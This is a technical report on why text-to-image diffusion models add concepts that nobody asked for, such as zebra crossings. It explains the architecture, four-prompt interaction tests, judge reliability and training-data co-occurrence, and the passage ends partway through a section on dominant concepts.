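# Compositional interference and unintended concept activation in text-to-image diffusion models

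## From prompt to image, and what counts as an unrequested concept

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It starts from random noise and removes that noise over a number of steps, guided by the prompt at every step. The pictures mostly show what the user asked for, but sometimes they also show things the user didn't ask for, and these additions can be oddly systematic.

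The standard example of an unrequested concept comes from *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022). Given the prompt "a zebra and a street", OpenAI's image model DALL·E 2 produced pictures that mostly contained a pedestrian crossing, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The crossings disappeared with the prompt "a zebra and a gravel street". Rassin and colleagues suspect that the model added them because a zebra's stripes resemble the painted ones. The word "zebra" may also have contributed, since British English calls such a crossing a zebra crossing.

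Newer models make similar mistakes. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) asked Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 for "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station" and got a zebra crossing with no animal. They report related errors in Google's closed model Nano Banana. Explaining where the crossing comes from requires knowing what happens between the prompt and the picture.

### From words to vectors

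OpenAI has not released DALL·E 2's code, so most work on mechanisms uses models that anyone can download, mainly Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1. Black Forest Labs had not published a technical account of FLUX.1's architecture when *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) reconstructed it from the source code.

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. FLUX.1, for example, splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an". A language model called the text encoder then turns each token into a vector before image generation begins. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images so that a caption and its picture receive similar vectors. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP with T5, a Google language model trained only on text, while Qwen-Image takes its vectors from a vision-language model, as *DiTailed*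 (2026) notes. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) also uses a vision-language model, one with 24 billion parameters. Findings about CLIP therefore may not hold for current systems.

Inside the encoder, tokens exchange information, so the vector produced for each token, its token representation, reflects the surrounding words as well as the word itself. This is usually desirable, since the vector for "cat" in "a blue cat" should carry some of the meaning of "blue". But Kaplan and colleagues found that in "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" comes to represent a pool table, and an image generated from that vector alone shows one. This is an example of semantic leakage, where the meaning of one prompt element alters how an unrelated element is encoded or drawn. Kaplan and colleagues use the term only when the prompt is clearly unambiguous and the image is wrong.

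The T5 text encoder passes information both ways along the prompt, while CLIP passes it only forwards. In the zebra prompt, "zebra" comes before "street", so under CLIP it can affect how "street" is encoded, but not the reverse. If the two nouns swapped places, "street" could affect "zebra" instead. Under T5, each noun can affect the other in either order.

In FLUX.1, T5 supplies a vector for each token, and CLIP supplies a single pooled vector for the whole prompt. The image network uses the pooled vector, together with the current step number, to adjust its layers. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) remark in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, that a pooled vector keeps only coarse information about the text. Coarse information may still be enough to suggest a crossing, and correcting the T5 vectors leaves the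 pooled vector unchanged.

### From noise to a picture

Most current models run the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, rather than on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a smaller grid of numbers and restore it, and then ran diffusion on that grid. In FLUX.1, a 512 by 512 pixel image corresponds to a latent of 64 by 64 cells with 16 numbers each, about a twelfth as many numbers as in the image. The model groups the cells into two-by-two blocks, which leaves 1,024 image positions.

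Generation begins with a latent full of random numbers. The denoiser, a U-Net in older models and a transformer in newer ones, receives this latent, the step number and the text vectors, and predicts how to make the latent less noisy. A sampler applies part of the prediction, and the denoiser runs again. Stable Diffusion commonly takes 50 steps, and the fast version of FLUX.1 takes four. After the last step, the second half of the autoencoder turns the latent into pixels in one pass.

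What exactly the denoiser predicts varies. In Stable Diffusion it is the noise: during training, engineers add known noise to the latent of a real image, and the network learns to recover that noise. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use rectified flow, which mixes an image latent $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line,

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon ,$$

and trains the network to predict the direction of the line, $\epsilon - x_0$. The sampler follows that direction backwards, from $t=1$ to $t=0$. For a diagnosis the difference matters little. Timing matters more, because coarse structure forms early and detail late. In Stable Diffusion, Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, observed, the last steps no longer move objects about. So a crossing that is to span the whole road probably has its place well before the picture looks like anything.

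### Cross-attention

In a U-Net the text reaches the image through cross-attention. Rombach and colleagues give each such layer the form

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K=W_K\,c,\qquad V=W_V\,c .$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's internal representation of the noisy latent, with one row per image position, and $c$ holds the token representations, one row per token. The three matrices $W$ are learned, and $d$ is the length of a query or key vector.

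Each image position has a query and each token has a key. Their dot product measures how well the token matches the position. Softmax turns the scores at each position into positive weights that sum to one. Each token also has a value, the content it can pass on, and the position receives the weighted average of all the values.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a position scores 2 for "zebra", 1 for "street" and 0 for the only other token. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The formula doesn't reserve a position for one word, so a position that may well end up as part of the animal still gives "street" almost a quarter of the weight.

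A token's cross-attention map shows its weights at all positions, and researchers often use it to see where a word acts. The map shows how much each position takes from the token but not what the token's value vector contains. If the vector for "street" already encodes stripes from "zebra", the map for "street" can cover the road and look normal even though a pedestrian crossing is forming there.

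Keys and values depend on the text alone. The U-Net never alters the token representations, so every layer starts from the same ones at every step. This makes $W_K$ and $W_V$ convenient to edit, though they are not always small. In *Empty Space*, Novello and Tonello (2026) count 19 million parameters in these matrices for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million for its larger successor, SDXL.

### Joint attention

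Esser and colleagues argued that feeding the network a fixed text representation is not ideal, and built Stable Diffusion 3 around a different mechanism, joint attention. FLUX.1 uses it too. Text and image tokens each produce queries, keys and values, and the layer strings the two sets together. In the notation of *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), with $t$ for text and $v$ for visual,

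$$K=[K_t;K_v],\qquad V=[V_t;V_v].$$

The attention formula stays the same, but each text or image query is now compared with every key in the combined list. FLUX.1 at 512 by 512 pixels has 512 text positions and 1,024 image positions, so each query meets 1,536 keys. The layer then splits the result back into text and image and passes both updated parts to the next layer. This single operation replaces cross-attention and the separate self-attention operations for text and image, as *Generative Models* (2026) points out.

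The first part of the network uses separate weights for text and image. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) describes this part of FLUX.1 as 19 "double-stream" blocks, in which text and image interact only through joint attention. The 38 "single-stream" blocks that follow process both together.

This makes interference harder to diagnose. In a U-Net, the vectors for "zebra" and "street" can alter each other only in the text encoder. In FLUX.1, they can do so again in every block, and the half-formed image can alter both. Clean vectors at the encoder's output therefore do not rule out interference in the text vectors later in the model. Changes to the text vectors do not accumulate across denoising steps, because each step starts again from the encoder's original output and only the latent carries over.

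### Guidance

Left to itself, a denoiser often follows the prompt rather weakly. The usual remedy is guidance. At each step the denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}$, and the sampler uses

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}+s\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}}-\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}).$$

A scale $s$ of 0 ignores the prompt, a scale of 1 gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and larger values go further in the same direction. Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* and write it as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_{\text{cond}}-w\,\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}$, where $s=1+w$. They get both predictions from one network by randomly replacing the condition with an empty one during training. According to *Diffusion Models* (2025), the difference between the predictions works as a learned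 direction towards the prompt, provided the network responds roughly linearly to small changes in the text vectors.

Guidance does not distinguish what the user wanted from what the prompt brought along. Suppose that one component of the prediction favours a striped animal and another favours stripes on the road. Again the numbers are invented:

| Component | Without prompt | With prompt | Difference | Guided, $s=5$ |
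|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped animal | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.10 |
| Stripes on the road | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

At a guidance scale of 1, the push towards a crossing is 0.14, hardly more than the 0.10 present without any prompt. At a scale of 5, it is 0.30. Lowering the scale from 5 to 1 would roughly halve this push, but it would also cut the push towards a zebra to about a quarter.

Not every model computes this sum. According to Greenberg, FLUX.1's code runs the transformer once per step, with the guidance scale as an input. Each step therefore produces only one prediction, and a method that needs the difference between two predictions has to obtain it another way.

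### Concepts, activations and feature directions

In this report, a concept is an object, property, style or type of scene that a viewer can recognise in an image. An activation is the vector that a layer of the network computes at one position during one run of the denoiser. Because the denoiser runs many times, each position has a series of activations, which Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) call a trajectory in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*.

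A feature connects the two. It is a direction in the space of activations that tends to be active for one recognisable thing, stripes for example. Researchers find such directions by training a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i z_i\,d_i .$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature direction, $b$ is a constant, and $z_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. Almost all the $z_i$ are zero on any given input. The literature also calls $z_i$ an activation, but "strength" is less confusing. Setting one $z_i$ to zero before the network continues removes that feature's contribution to the sum. Several of the repairs build on this step.

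Features and concepts do not match one to one. When Mazur and colleagues name a feature in a case study, they are often referring to a group of two to six features that respond to the same tokens. Someone who reports finding "the crossing feature" may have found one of several, and the same direction may also represent striped shirts.

### Four ways to get something nobody asked for

An unrequested concept is an object, property, style or scene type that appears in the image even though the prompt neither names it nor implies it to an ordinary reader. For example, a street implies a road surface and probably some buildings, so these do not count as unrequested. A crossing does count, because a street does not imply one, even though many streets have them.

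In some cases, it is unclear whether a concept counts as unrequested. Kaplan and colleagues got a fashion runway for "a businesswoman on a runway" and an airport runway for "a businessman on a runway". Each picture is a fair reading of its prompt, so the fault shows only when one compares the two.

The clear cases fall into four kinds, all of which Rassin and colleagues documented in DALL·E 2.

A model may depict two senses of one word in the same image. For example, the prompt "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" produced both the animal and a baseball bat. A human reader also sees that "bat" is ambiguous, but interprets it in only one sense.

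One object's property may spread to another. With the prompt "a fish and a gold ingot", the fish also turned golden and even came to look like a goldfish. The prompt names gold, so the unrequested concept is the golden fish rather than the colour.

Two elements of a prompt may together evoke a third thing, as when "zebra" and "street" produce a zebra crossing. Rassin and colleagues instead describe "zebra" as being interpreted twice, as an animal and as a modifier of "street", which makes the crossing a property of the street. The image fits both descriptions, but they imply different places to look for evidence. If Rassin and colleagues are right, the representation of the street should contain traces of the zebra. Alternatively, "zebra" and "street" may each make a crossing slightly more likely, but produce one only in combination. That would be compositional interference if the words'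 separate effects do not account for the result. The gravel prompt cannot distinguish between these explanations, since gravel streets seldom have crossings, with or without a zebra.

Finally, a prompt may evoke a thing that it never names. The bird in "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" fits the description of a crane, and DALL·E 2 generated it together with a construction crane. In some pictures the border between the two was hard to make out. Because the prompt doesn't include the word "crane", a filter that looks for suspicious words would not flag it.

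### Failures that need a different repair

Some other errors look similar but need different remedies, such as leaving out a requested object. Chefer and colleagues give the example of "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", for which Stable Diffusion drew the bowl but not the cat. They trace such omissions to cross-attention, where nothing guarantees that every token gets a substantial weight at some position. The remedy is to strengthen the missing concept rather than weaken an unrequested one. Both errors can occur in the same image. The zebra at the bus station was missing and a crossing had taken its place, so removing the crossing would still have left the image without a zebra.

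Models can also swap properties between objects. *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "a pink sunflower and a yellow flamingo", for which models may draw a yellow sunflower and a pink flamingo. The image contains every requested object and colour but pairs them wrongly, so suppressing pink or yellow would make it worse. The difference between swapping and spreading properties is small, but the same paper includes a clear case of spreading, in which images for "a spiky bowl and a green cat" showed the spikes on a plant that the prompt had not requested.

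Some pictures are disturbing as a whole even though the user requested every part. For example, a model that exactly follows the invented prompt "a smiling family in front of a burning house" shows people who seem to be enjoying a disaster. The user may have wanted that or may not have thought about it. Either way, the picture contains no extra object to find and remove, so a safeguard against such images has to act on the combination while still allowing families and fires separately.

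## Testing whether the combination causes the unrequested concept

A picture of a zebra on a pedestrian crossing doesn't show why the model drew the crossing. The model may draw crossings on most streets, regardless of the animal, or it may put stripes on the ground near any zebra. Distinguishing these explanations requires several prompts and many images but not access to the model's code, so the test also works on closed systems.

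### The procedure

The tester compares a challenge prompt, which should trigger the unrequested concept, with a control prompt, a minimally changed version that should not.

1. Turn the suspected concept into a yes-or-no question that someone can answer from the picture alone, such as "Do painted bars cross the road?" Settle the wording before generating any test images.
2. Write the challenge prompt and the controls. Change one element at a time and keep the word order, which matters in a CLIP encoder.
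3. Decide how many images to make and list the seeds, the numbers that fix the random starting noise. Use the same seeds for every prompt, but not the ones that first raised the suspicion.
4. Shuffle the images and have people label them without seeing the prompts. They should also record whether the requested objects are there.
5. Compare how often the concept appears under each prompt.

Labellers can never be completely blind to the prompt, because anyone who sees a horse can guess that the prompt mentioned one. It helps if they don't know what the test is for. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image models, asked three people each question, hid the model's name and the automatic judge's answers from them, and used the majority answer.

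Recording whether the requested objects appear matters because a model can avoid drawing a crossing by drawing no street. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this when testing prompts that forbid something. For example, an image generated for "a non-wooden bench" fails the test if it contains no bench.

### The DALL·E 2 experiment

Rassin and colleagues introduced this kind of comparison for unrequested concepts. They generated 12 images for each prompt and counted how many showed the effect.

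| Effect | Challenge prompts | Control prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One word drawn in two senses (17 prompts) | 80.3% | none used |
| One property shared by two objects (6 pairs) | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| An object that also acts as a property (10 pairs) | 92.5% | 6.6% |

The paper reports that the 80.3% figure is based on 216 images, but 17 prompts with 12 images each make 204. The counts for the individual prompts add up to 164 of 204, or 80.4%, so the error barely changes the percentage.

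The results vary widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. In the second row, all the control images that contained the unrequested concept came from two of the six pairs. "A football near groceries" produced a basket in 5 of 12 images, presumably because groceries often come in baskets. The other pair tested whether "ladybug" makes a person in the same picture female. The person was female in 11 of 12 images with "ladybug", but also in 6 of 12 with plain "bug". That is much weaker evidence than the golden fish, which appeared in all 12 images with a gold ingot and in none with a plain ingot.

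A prompt describing a tall, long-necked bird at a construction site, without the word "crane", produced both kinds of crane, the bird and the machine, in 12 of 12 images. The prompt "a bird and a construction site" produced both in none. Rassin and colleagues took this as evidence that the model first maps the description to a concept and then draws that concept. The counts fit that account, but "tall" and "long-necked" also describe the machine. Testing a prompt with a tall, long-necked giraffe at a construction site would help to separate the two explanations. If construction cranes appeared there too, the shape words would be enough to explain them.

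In preliminary trials, the much smaller DALL·E mini did not show these effects, and Stable Diffusion seemed to show them less often. Rassin and colleagues suspect that these models only looked better because they followed prompts less reliably. For example, if a model leaves the zebra out of an image, that image can hardly show how the zebra affects the street.

### Four prompts instead of two

In the zebra experiment, 10 of 12 images for "a zebra and a street" had a crossing, compared with 0 of 12 for "a zebra and a gravel street". If both prompts produced crossings at the same rate, a split this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.00003 (Fisher's exact test, one-sided), so chance is not a plausible explanation.

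But the comparison shows only that the kind of street matters. Rassin and colleagues write that a control has to rule out the possibility that the model draws the property regardless of the other object. The gravel prompt can't do this because it changes the street and keeps the zebra. A prompt that replaces the zebra instead, such as "a horse and a street," could rule it out.

A full test of the combination needs four prompts. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two elements, $a_0$ and $b_0$ neutral substitutes for them, and $P(c\mid a,b)$ the probability that an image for the prompt with $a$ and $b$ contains the concept $c$. The interaction is

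$$I=P(c\mid a,b)-P(c\mid a,b_0)-P(c\mid a_0,b)+P(c\mid a_0,b_0).$$

$I$ is the amount $b$ adds when $a$ is present, minus the amount it adds when $a$ is absent. If $I$ is zero, the separate effects of the two elements add up to the full result. If $I$ is positive, the pair produces the concept more often than the sum of their separate effects implies, which is compositional interference.

For the zebra, two of the four rates are missing. The last two columns fill them in with hypothetical counts:

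| Prompt | Measured | Hypothetical case 1 | Hypothetical case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a zebra and a street | 10/12 | 10/12 | 10/12 |
| a zebra and a gravel street | 0/12 | 0/12 | 0/12 |
| a horse and a street | not run | 1/12 | 9/12 |
| a horse and a gravel street | not run | 0/12 | 0/12 |
| Interaction $I$ | unknown | 0.75 | 0.08 |

In case 1, the crossing depends on both the zebra and the street. In case 2, DALL·E 2 tends to put crossings on streets, and the zebra has little effect. The published counts are compatible with either case.

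Gravel is also a poor neutral substitute. The crossing rate on gravel will be close to zero for both animals, so $I$ reduces to the difference between the zebra and horse rates on an ordinary street, which doesn't show whether adding a zebra produces crossings on every paved surface. "A zebra and a car park" would be more informative, since a crossing could well appear there. Horses may have their own associations, such as carriages, so the test is worth repeating with a cow or a donkey.

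Sampling error in each of the four rates adds to the uncertainty in $I$. If the images are independent and each prompt has $n$ of them, the standard error of $I$ is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$. A 95% interval can therefore extend up to 0.57 on either side of the estimate with 12 images per prompt, and about 0.2 with 100. Twelve images per prompt are enough to establish a difference as large as 10 images versus 0, but too few to measure a moderate interaction.

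Even a well-supported interaction does not prove that the two words affect each other inside the network. Suppose a crossing has a 4% chance of appearing with neither word in the prompt, and each word multiplies the odds by six. The chance is then 20% with either word alone and 60% with both, so $I$ is 0.24, even though each word has the same effect on the odds with or without the other. To find where the meanings mix, researchers have to intervene in the model, as Kaplan and colleagues do when they generate images from selected token vectors alone.

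### Seeds and striking prompts

Some seeds work better than others for particular tasks. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on prompts for exactly four objects of various kinds. The best seed produced correct images 38.3% of the time and the worst 17.5%. If the challenge prompt and its control run on different seeds, a difference between the seeds can be mistaken for an effect of the wording.

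Changing the seed made almost no difference to the results in *VisualPrompter* (2025), but those results were averaged over more than a thousand prompts. A test of one zebra prompt lacks that averaging, so the seed can affect its result more. Generating more images per prompt helps. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), averaging four images per prompt instead of using one cut the noise in the benchmark score from 1.3 to 0.6 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and from 2.4 to 1.2 for FLUX.2-klein.

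Having too few labellers is also a problem. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) drew small samples from a large pool of human ratings. Some of these samples led to the conclusion that Stable Diffusion's images matched their captions better than real photographs did.

A larger sample can't correct for how researchers chose the prompts. Rassin and colleagues wrote theirs by hand to bring out the effects. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) instead gave 11 models 171 words with two or more unrelated meanings, each without context and with 50 seeds. People found more than one meaning in only about 5% of the images, compared with 80% in the DALL·E 2 experiment.

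Part of that gap comes from the different models and the missing context. Rassin and colleagues found that only two of their 17 ambiguous words, "bass" and "date", produced both meanings without a supporting context. Still, their 80% is the error rate for selected prompts and should not be read as the rate in everyday use. Researchers who report a striking prompt should also report how many others they tried first.

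### When a model does the labelling

Labelling hundreds of images by hand is slow, so many researchers use a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) to label them. These models can be very accurate on clear questions. In *KnowVis* (2026), the model's answers to individual checklist questions matched human labels about 98% of the time on 480 images. *GenOlympiad* reports 95.3% agreement on pass or fail, but only 68.4% on questions that require particular visual evidence when the model has to answer them directly.

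A judge's accuracy depends heavily on how its questions are worded. Elfatairy and colleagues compared eight judges with human labels on 600 images, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (100 is perfect). The best judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 48.2 with a single question about the whole prompt and 74.3 with a separate question for each element. With negatively worded questions, such as "is the bench non-wooden?", its score fell to 66.5. So "Is there a crossing?" is better than "Is the road free of crossings?" Even with the better question, a weak judge may report too many crossings, because weaker judges lean towards "yes", as *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) found on 1,810 hand-labelled questions.

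Judges also tend to report what a scene usually contains, which is a more worrying error for this test. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave five models altered pictures of familiar things, such as a bird with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models counted correctly only 17% of the time, mostly giving the usual number instead. Blanking out the background raised accuracy by 21 points. Vo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which judges often still reported an object after researchers had removed it from its usual scene. A judge shown a picture of a zebra on a street may therefore report a zebra crossing that isn't there.

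The harm from the judge's errors depends on whether their rates differ between prompts. Suppose the judge recognises a share $s$ of the real crossings and reports a false one in a share $f$ of the images without any. If both shares are the same for all four prompts, the false alarms cancel and the measured interaction is $(s-f)\,I$, which understates a real interaction but doesn't create one where none exists. If the judge reports false crossings in 15% of the images with both a zebra and a street and in no others, the test will show an interaction of 0.15 even if the model never draws a crossing. The remedy is to label a sample of images from each of the four prompts by hand.

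Overall agreement between the judge and people won't reveal such a problem when the concept is rare. The judge that Kaskov and colleagues used agreed with people on about 92% of images, but a judge that always answered "no" would have done better, because people saw no doubled meaning in 95% of them. The judge's errors also exaggerated the benefit of a fix in which a language model expanded the one-word prompts for PixArt-α, an open image model. The rate of doubled meanings fell from 9.58% to 5.66% according to the judge, a drop of 41%, but from 5.54% to 5.03% according to people, a drop of 9%.

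Object detectors, which find and name things in an image, avoid the problem of wording, and Elfatairy and colleagues' detector-based scoring reached a kappa of 72. But detectors go out of date as image models change. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that the older GenEval benchmark's detector had marked wrong, and judged 190 of them correct. People also have to check the hard cases, whichever tool scores the rest. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), combinations and relations between objects accounted for 53% of the disagreements between human and automatic labels.

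### Words on a sign that change the scene

Current models make a related error when the prompt asks for written words in the picture. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a prompt requests a bus station with a sign that reads "A brown leather suitcase by the door", models often draw a suitcase as well as the sign. The paper calls this rendered-text semantic leakage.

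Half of the 60 target concepts were local, such as a dog, and half affected the whole image, such as a watercolour style. Each target had three phrasings as text to be written, and the scenes varied in how plausible the target would be in them. This gave six requests per target and 360 images per model.

To prevent the judge from relying on the words on the sign, the researchers located them with text-recognition software and blurred them or covered them with a flat colour. Qwen3-VL-32B then answered two questions about whether the target appeared in the rest of the picture. A combined score above 0.5 counted as leakage. According to human labels, 97% of the flagged cases were real leakage, and the rule caught 82% of all real cases, so it missed leakage more often than it flagged it wrongly.

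The control images used the same scenes with different words, including a made-up word. None scored above 0.5 for the target. A made-up word is an unusually good neutral substitute here because it replaces the text without adding meaning. It would work less well as a replacement for "zebra", since the prompt would then no longer name an animal.

| Model | Share of requested words written | Average leakage score (0 to 1) | Targets that leaked in at least one of six images |
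|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-2-dev | 0.556 | 0.644 | 95.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.573 | 0.535 | 91.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.921 | 0.727 | 98.3% |
| Nano-Banana-2 | 0.943 | 0.669 | 98.3% |

The last column overstates how often a single user would see the problem. If each image had a 40% chance of leaking, about 95% of targets would leak at least once in six independent tries. The average score is a better guide, and it is still high. Two other open models, Z-Image-Turbo and LongCat, averaged about 0.38.

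The two commercial models, GPT-Image-2 and Nano-Banana-2, wrote the relevant word normally in 92% of the strong cases, so a failure to write the word does not explain why the suitcase appears in their images. Leakage was stronger in scenes where the target was plausible, although the control images showed no leakage in either kind of scene. The effect of the words therefore depended on the scene, which is an interaction in the sense of the formula.

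Li and colleagues also tried a repair on FLUX-2-dev, which they call selective semantic masking. They saw that the content of the scene emerged before the letters became legible as the image formed. This suggested weakening the meaning of the text early and restoring it in time for the lettering. They first removed parts of the prompt's embedding (its representation at the encoder's output) to find the dimensions that carried the meaning of the written words. They then masked those dimensions for the first 20 denoising steps.

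On 120 prompts written to provoke leakage, the leakage rate fell from 97.5% to 65.0%, and the model wrote the requested words about as well as before. On two sets of 100 ordinary prompts, the share of words written correctly fell from 98.5% to 95.0% on one set and from 93.7% to 86.7% on the other, whose images contained several pieces of text. The result shows that meaning and lettering can be partly separated, but most of the provoked images still leaked, and the reported results cover only one model.

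### Searching for associations nobody suspected

All these tests must start from a suspected concept. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for one. Its program, CompCon, gives two image models the same prompts and looks for concepts that only one of them adds.

A vision-language model receives the two sets of images in a grid, one row per model, and lists what appears more often in the first row. CLIP then measures how similar each image is to a listed item, such as "flames". With $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the similarities in the two models' images, a prompt counts as divergent if

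$$s_1>t \quad\text{and}\quad s_1-s_2>\delta .$$

The threshold $t$ ensures that the first model drew the item, and $\delta$ ensures that the second model drew it less clearly. The benchmark tests used $t = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

The next step is to find which prompts trigger the item. GPT-4o reads samples of divergent and non-divergent prompts and describes what only the divergent ones have in common. It then writes 25 new prompts that fit the description without directly mentioning the item. Both image models generate images from these prompts, and the description's score is the share of the prompts that turn out to be divergent. The program adds the new prompts to the pool, and GPT-4o writes another description. After several rounds, the program keeps the highest-scoring description.

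CompCon found that PixArt adds flames to images when the prompt is about strong emotions, for example behind an opera singer, while SDXL-Lightning does not. It also found that PixArt adds wet streets when the prompt is about loneliness or bleakness in a city.

To test CompCon against known answers, Dunlap and colleagues created 60 artificial differences by adding an item to the prompts on only one side of each comparison. CompCon's first guess at the added item averaged 0.60, where 1 is a full match and 0.5 is a partial match. VisDiff, an earlier program for describing differences between sets of images, averaged 0.47. The GPT-4o calls cost about 50 cents for the list of items and 2 cents for each further round on one item.

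The method detects differences between two models, so it can't find an unrequested concept that both models add, such as a crossing under the zebra. It also doesn't test whether a combination causes the concepts it finds. The wet streets seem to depend on both a bleak mood and a city, but either alone might be enough. Four prompts could settle this by placing a lonely or a cheerful figure on a city street or a country lane, since a lane can get wet too.

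## Why two harmless elements can produce a third

A four-prompt test can establish that a zebra and a street together produce zebra crossings, but not why. The cause may be the training images, in which some things nearly always appear together. It may be the probabilities that a diffusion model estimates, which don't generally split into one part per word. Or the network's representations of "zebra" and "street" may both overlap with a concept that neither word names. All three could contribute to the same crossing, because they concern the data, the distribution learned from it and the network's internal vectors, respectively. But they lead to different predictions, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

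### Habits learned from training images

A model trained on captioned pictures learns what a thing looks like and what usually appears with it, so it can add objects the prompt didn't request. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives examples such as a rider on every horse or oranges in a bowl of apples. A single element is enough to produce these additions, so if co-occurrence alone explains an unrequested object, that object should also appear when the prompt contains only the word associated with it.

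The best-known case with two elements is the prompt "a tea cup of iced coke". Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Translation* that SDXL, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney all drew the coke in a glass. They argue that because iced coke usually appears in a glass in the training images, asking for the drink also produces a glass, which replaces the cup.

To find more cases, the researchers picked 50 pairs by hand and had the language model GPT-3.5 extend the list to other drinks in the wrong container, animals in the wrong habitat and so on. It produced 499 usable pairs and wrote five prompts for each. Image models made four images per prompt, and people checked all 20 images for each pair. For 272 pairs, none was correct. The researchers attributed 173 of these failures to a hidden third concept and the rest to more familiar errors. Because they had asked GPT-3.5 for pairs that were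 likely to fail, the numbers don't measure how common such failures are.

The glass that appears when a prompt asks for iced coke in a tea cup is probably not compositional interference. If "iced coke" alone already produces a glass nearly every time, adding a tea cup can't raise the rate much, and the interaction $I$ for the glass is close to zero. The combination instead causes the model to leave out the cup. A zebra crossing that appears only when the prompt includes both a zebra and a street would be a different kind of failure, although both images contain an unrequested object.

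Zhao and colleagues' remedy, Mixture of Concept Experts, starts by prompting SDXL with only the concept that tends to get lost, here the tea cup, and switches to the whole prompt after the first denoising steps. Coarse structure forms early, so the cup can take shape before the coke has any influence. GPT-3.5 selects which concept comes first. The program then compares how well the finished image matches each concept, mainly by CLIP similarity, and moves the switching point if the difference is too large.

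With this method, more than half of the 173 pairs produced at least one correct image in 20. DALL·E 3 did about as well, while Attend-and-Excite, which strengthens neglected words through cross-attention, hardly helped. Comparing these results with a baseline of zero overstates the improvement, though, because the researchers had selected pairs that produced no correct images. A pair that succeeds 5% of the time has a 36% chance of producing no correct images in 20 tries, and a 64% chance of producing at least one in the next 20. Rerunning plain SDXL on the same pairs would have shown how much of the gain was due to chance. The poor result for Attend-and-Excite suggests that chance doesn't explain all of it.

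The same association can mislead automatic scoring. CLIP scored correct pictures of coke in a tea cup lower for "iced coke" than pictures of coke in a glass. When Zhao and colleagues checked newer models in July 2024, the plain prompt still failed on DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3. A longer prompt written by GPT-4 helped DALL·E 3, but not reliably.

A model can also add something when asked for a combination missing from its training data. When Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for pandas in unusual colours, it changed the background or the lighting instead of the fur. They suspect that its training data contained no pandas in other colours. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* also reports experiments with simple shapes, in which a model's success on an unseen combination depended on the product of its success rates for the separate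 abilities. Three abilities that each work 80% of the time would then work together about half the time.

*DOS* (2025) offers some evidence from captions. For each pair of objects, it divides the number of captions that mention both by the number that mention at least one. Objects that usually appear against different backgrounds shared captions significantly less often than objects with similar backgrounds, and combining such objects is one of the situations in which image models fail. This is a correlation, and the failures involve objects the prompt requested rather than unrequested objects that appear in the image.

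### Concepts learned from pictures that look alike

Co-occurrence doesn't explain why the model draws the coke's usual glass instead of the cup named in the prompt. Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, propose that a concept learned from very similar pictures becomes rigid and crowds out others. Their example is "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reliably drew the castle but rarely a coaster. Photographs of the castle look much the same, whereas coasters vary widely in shape and pattern.

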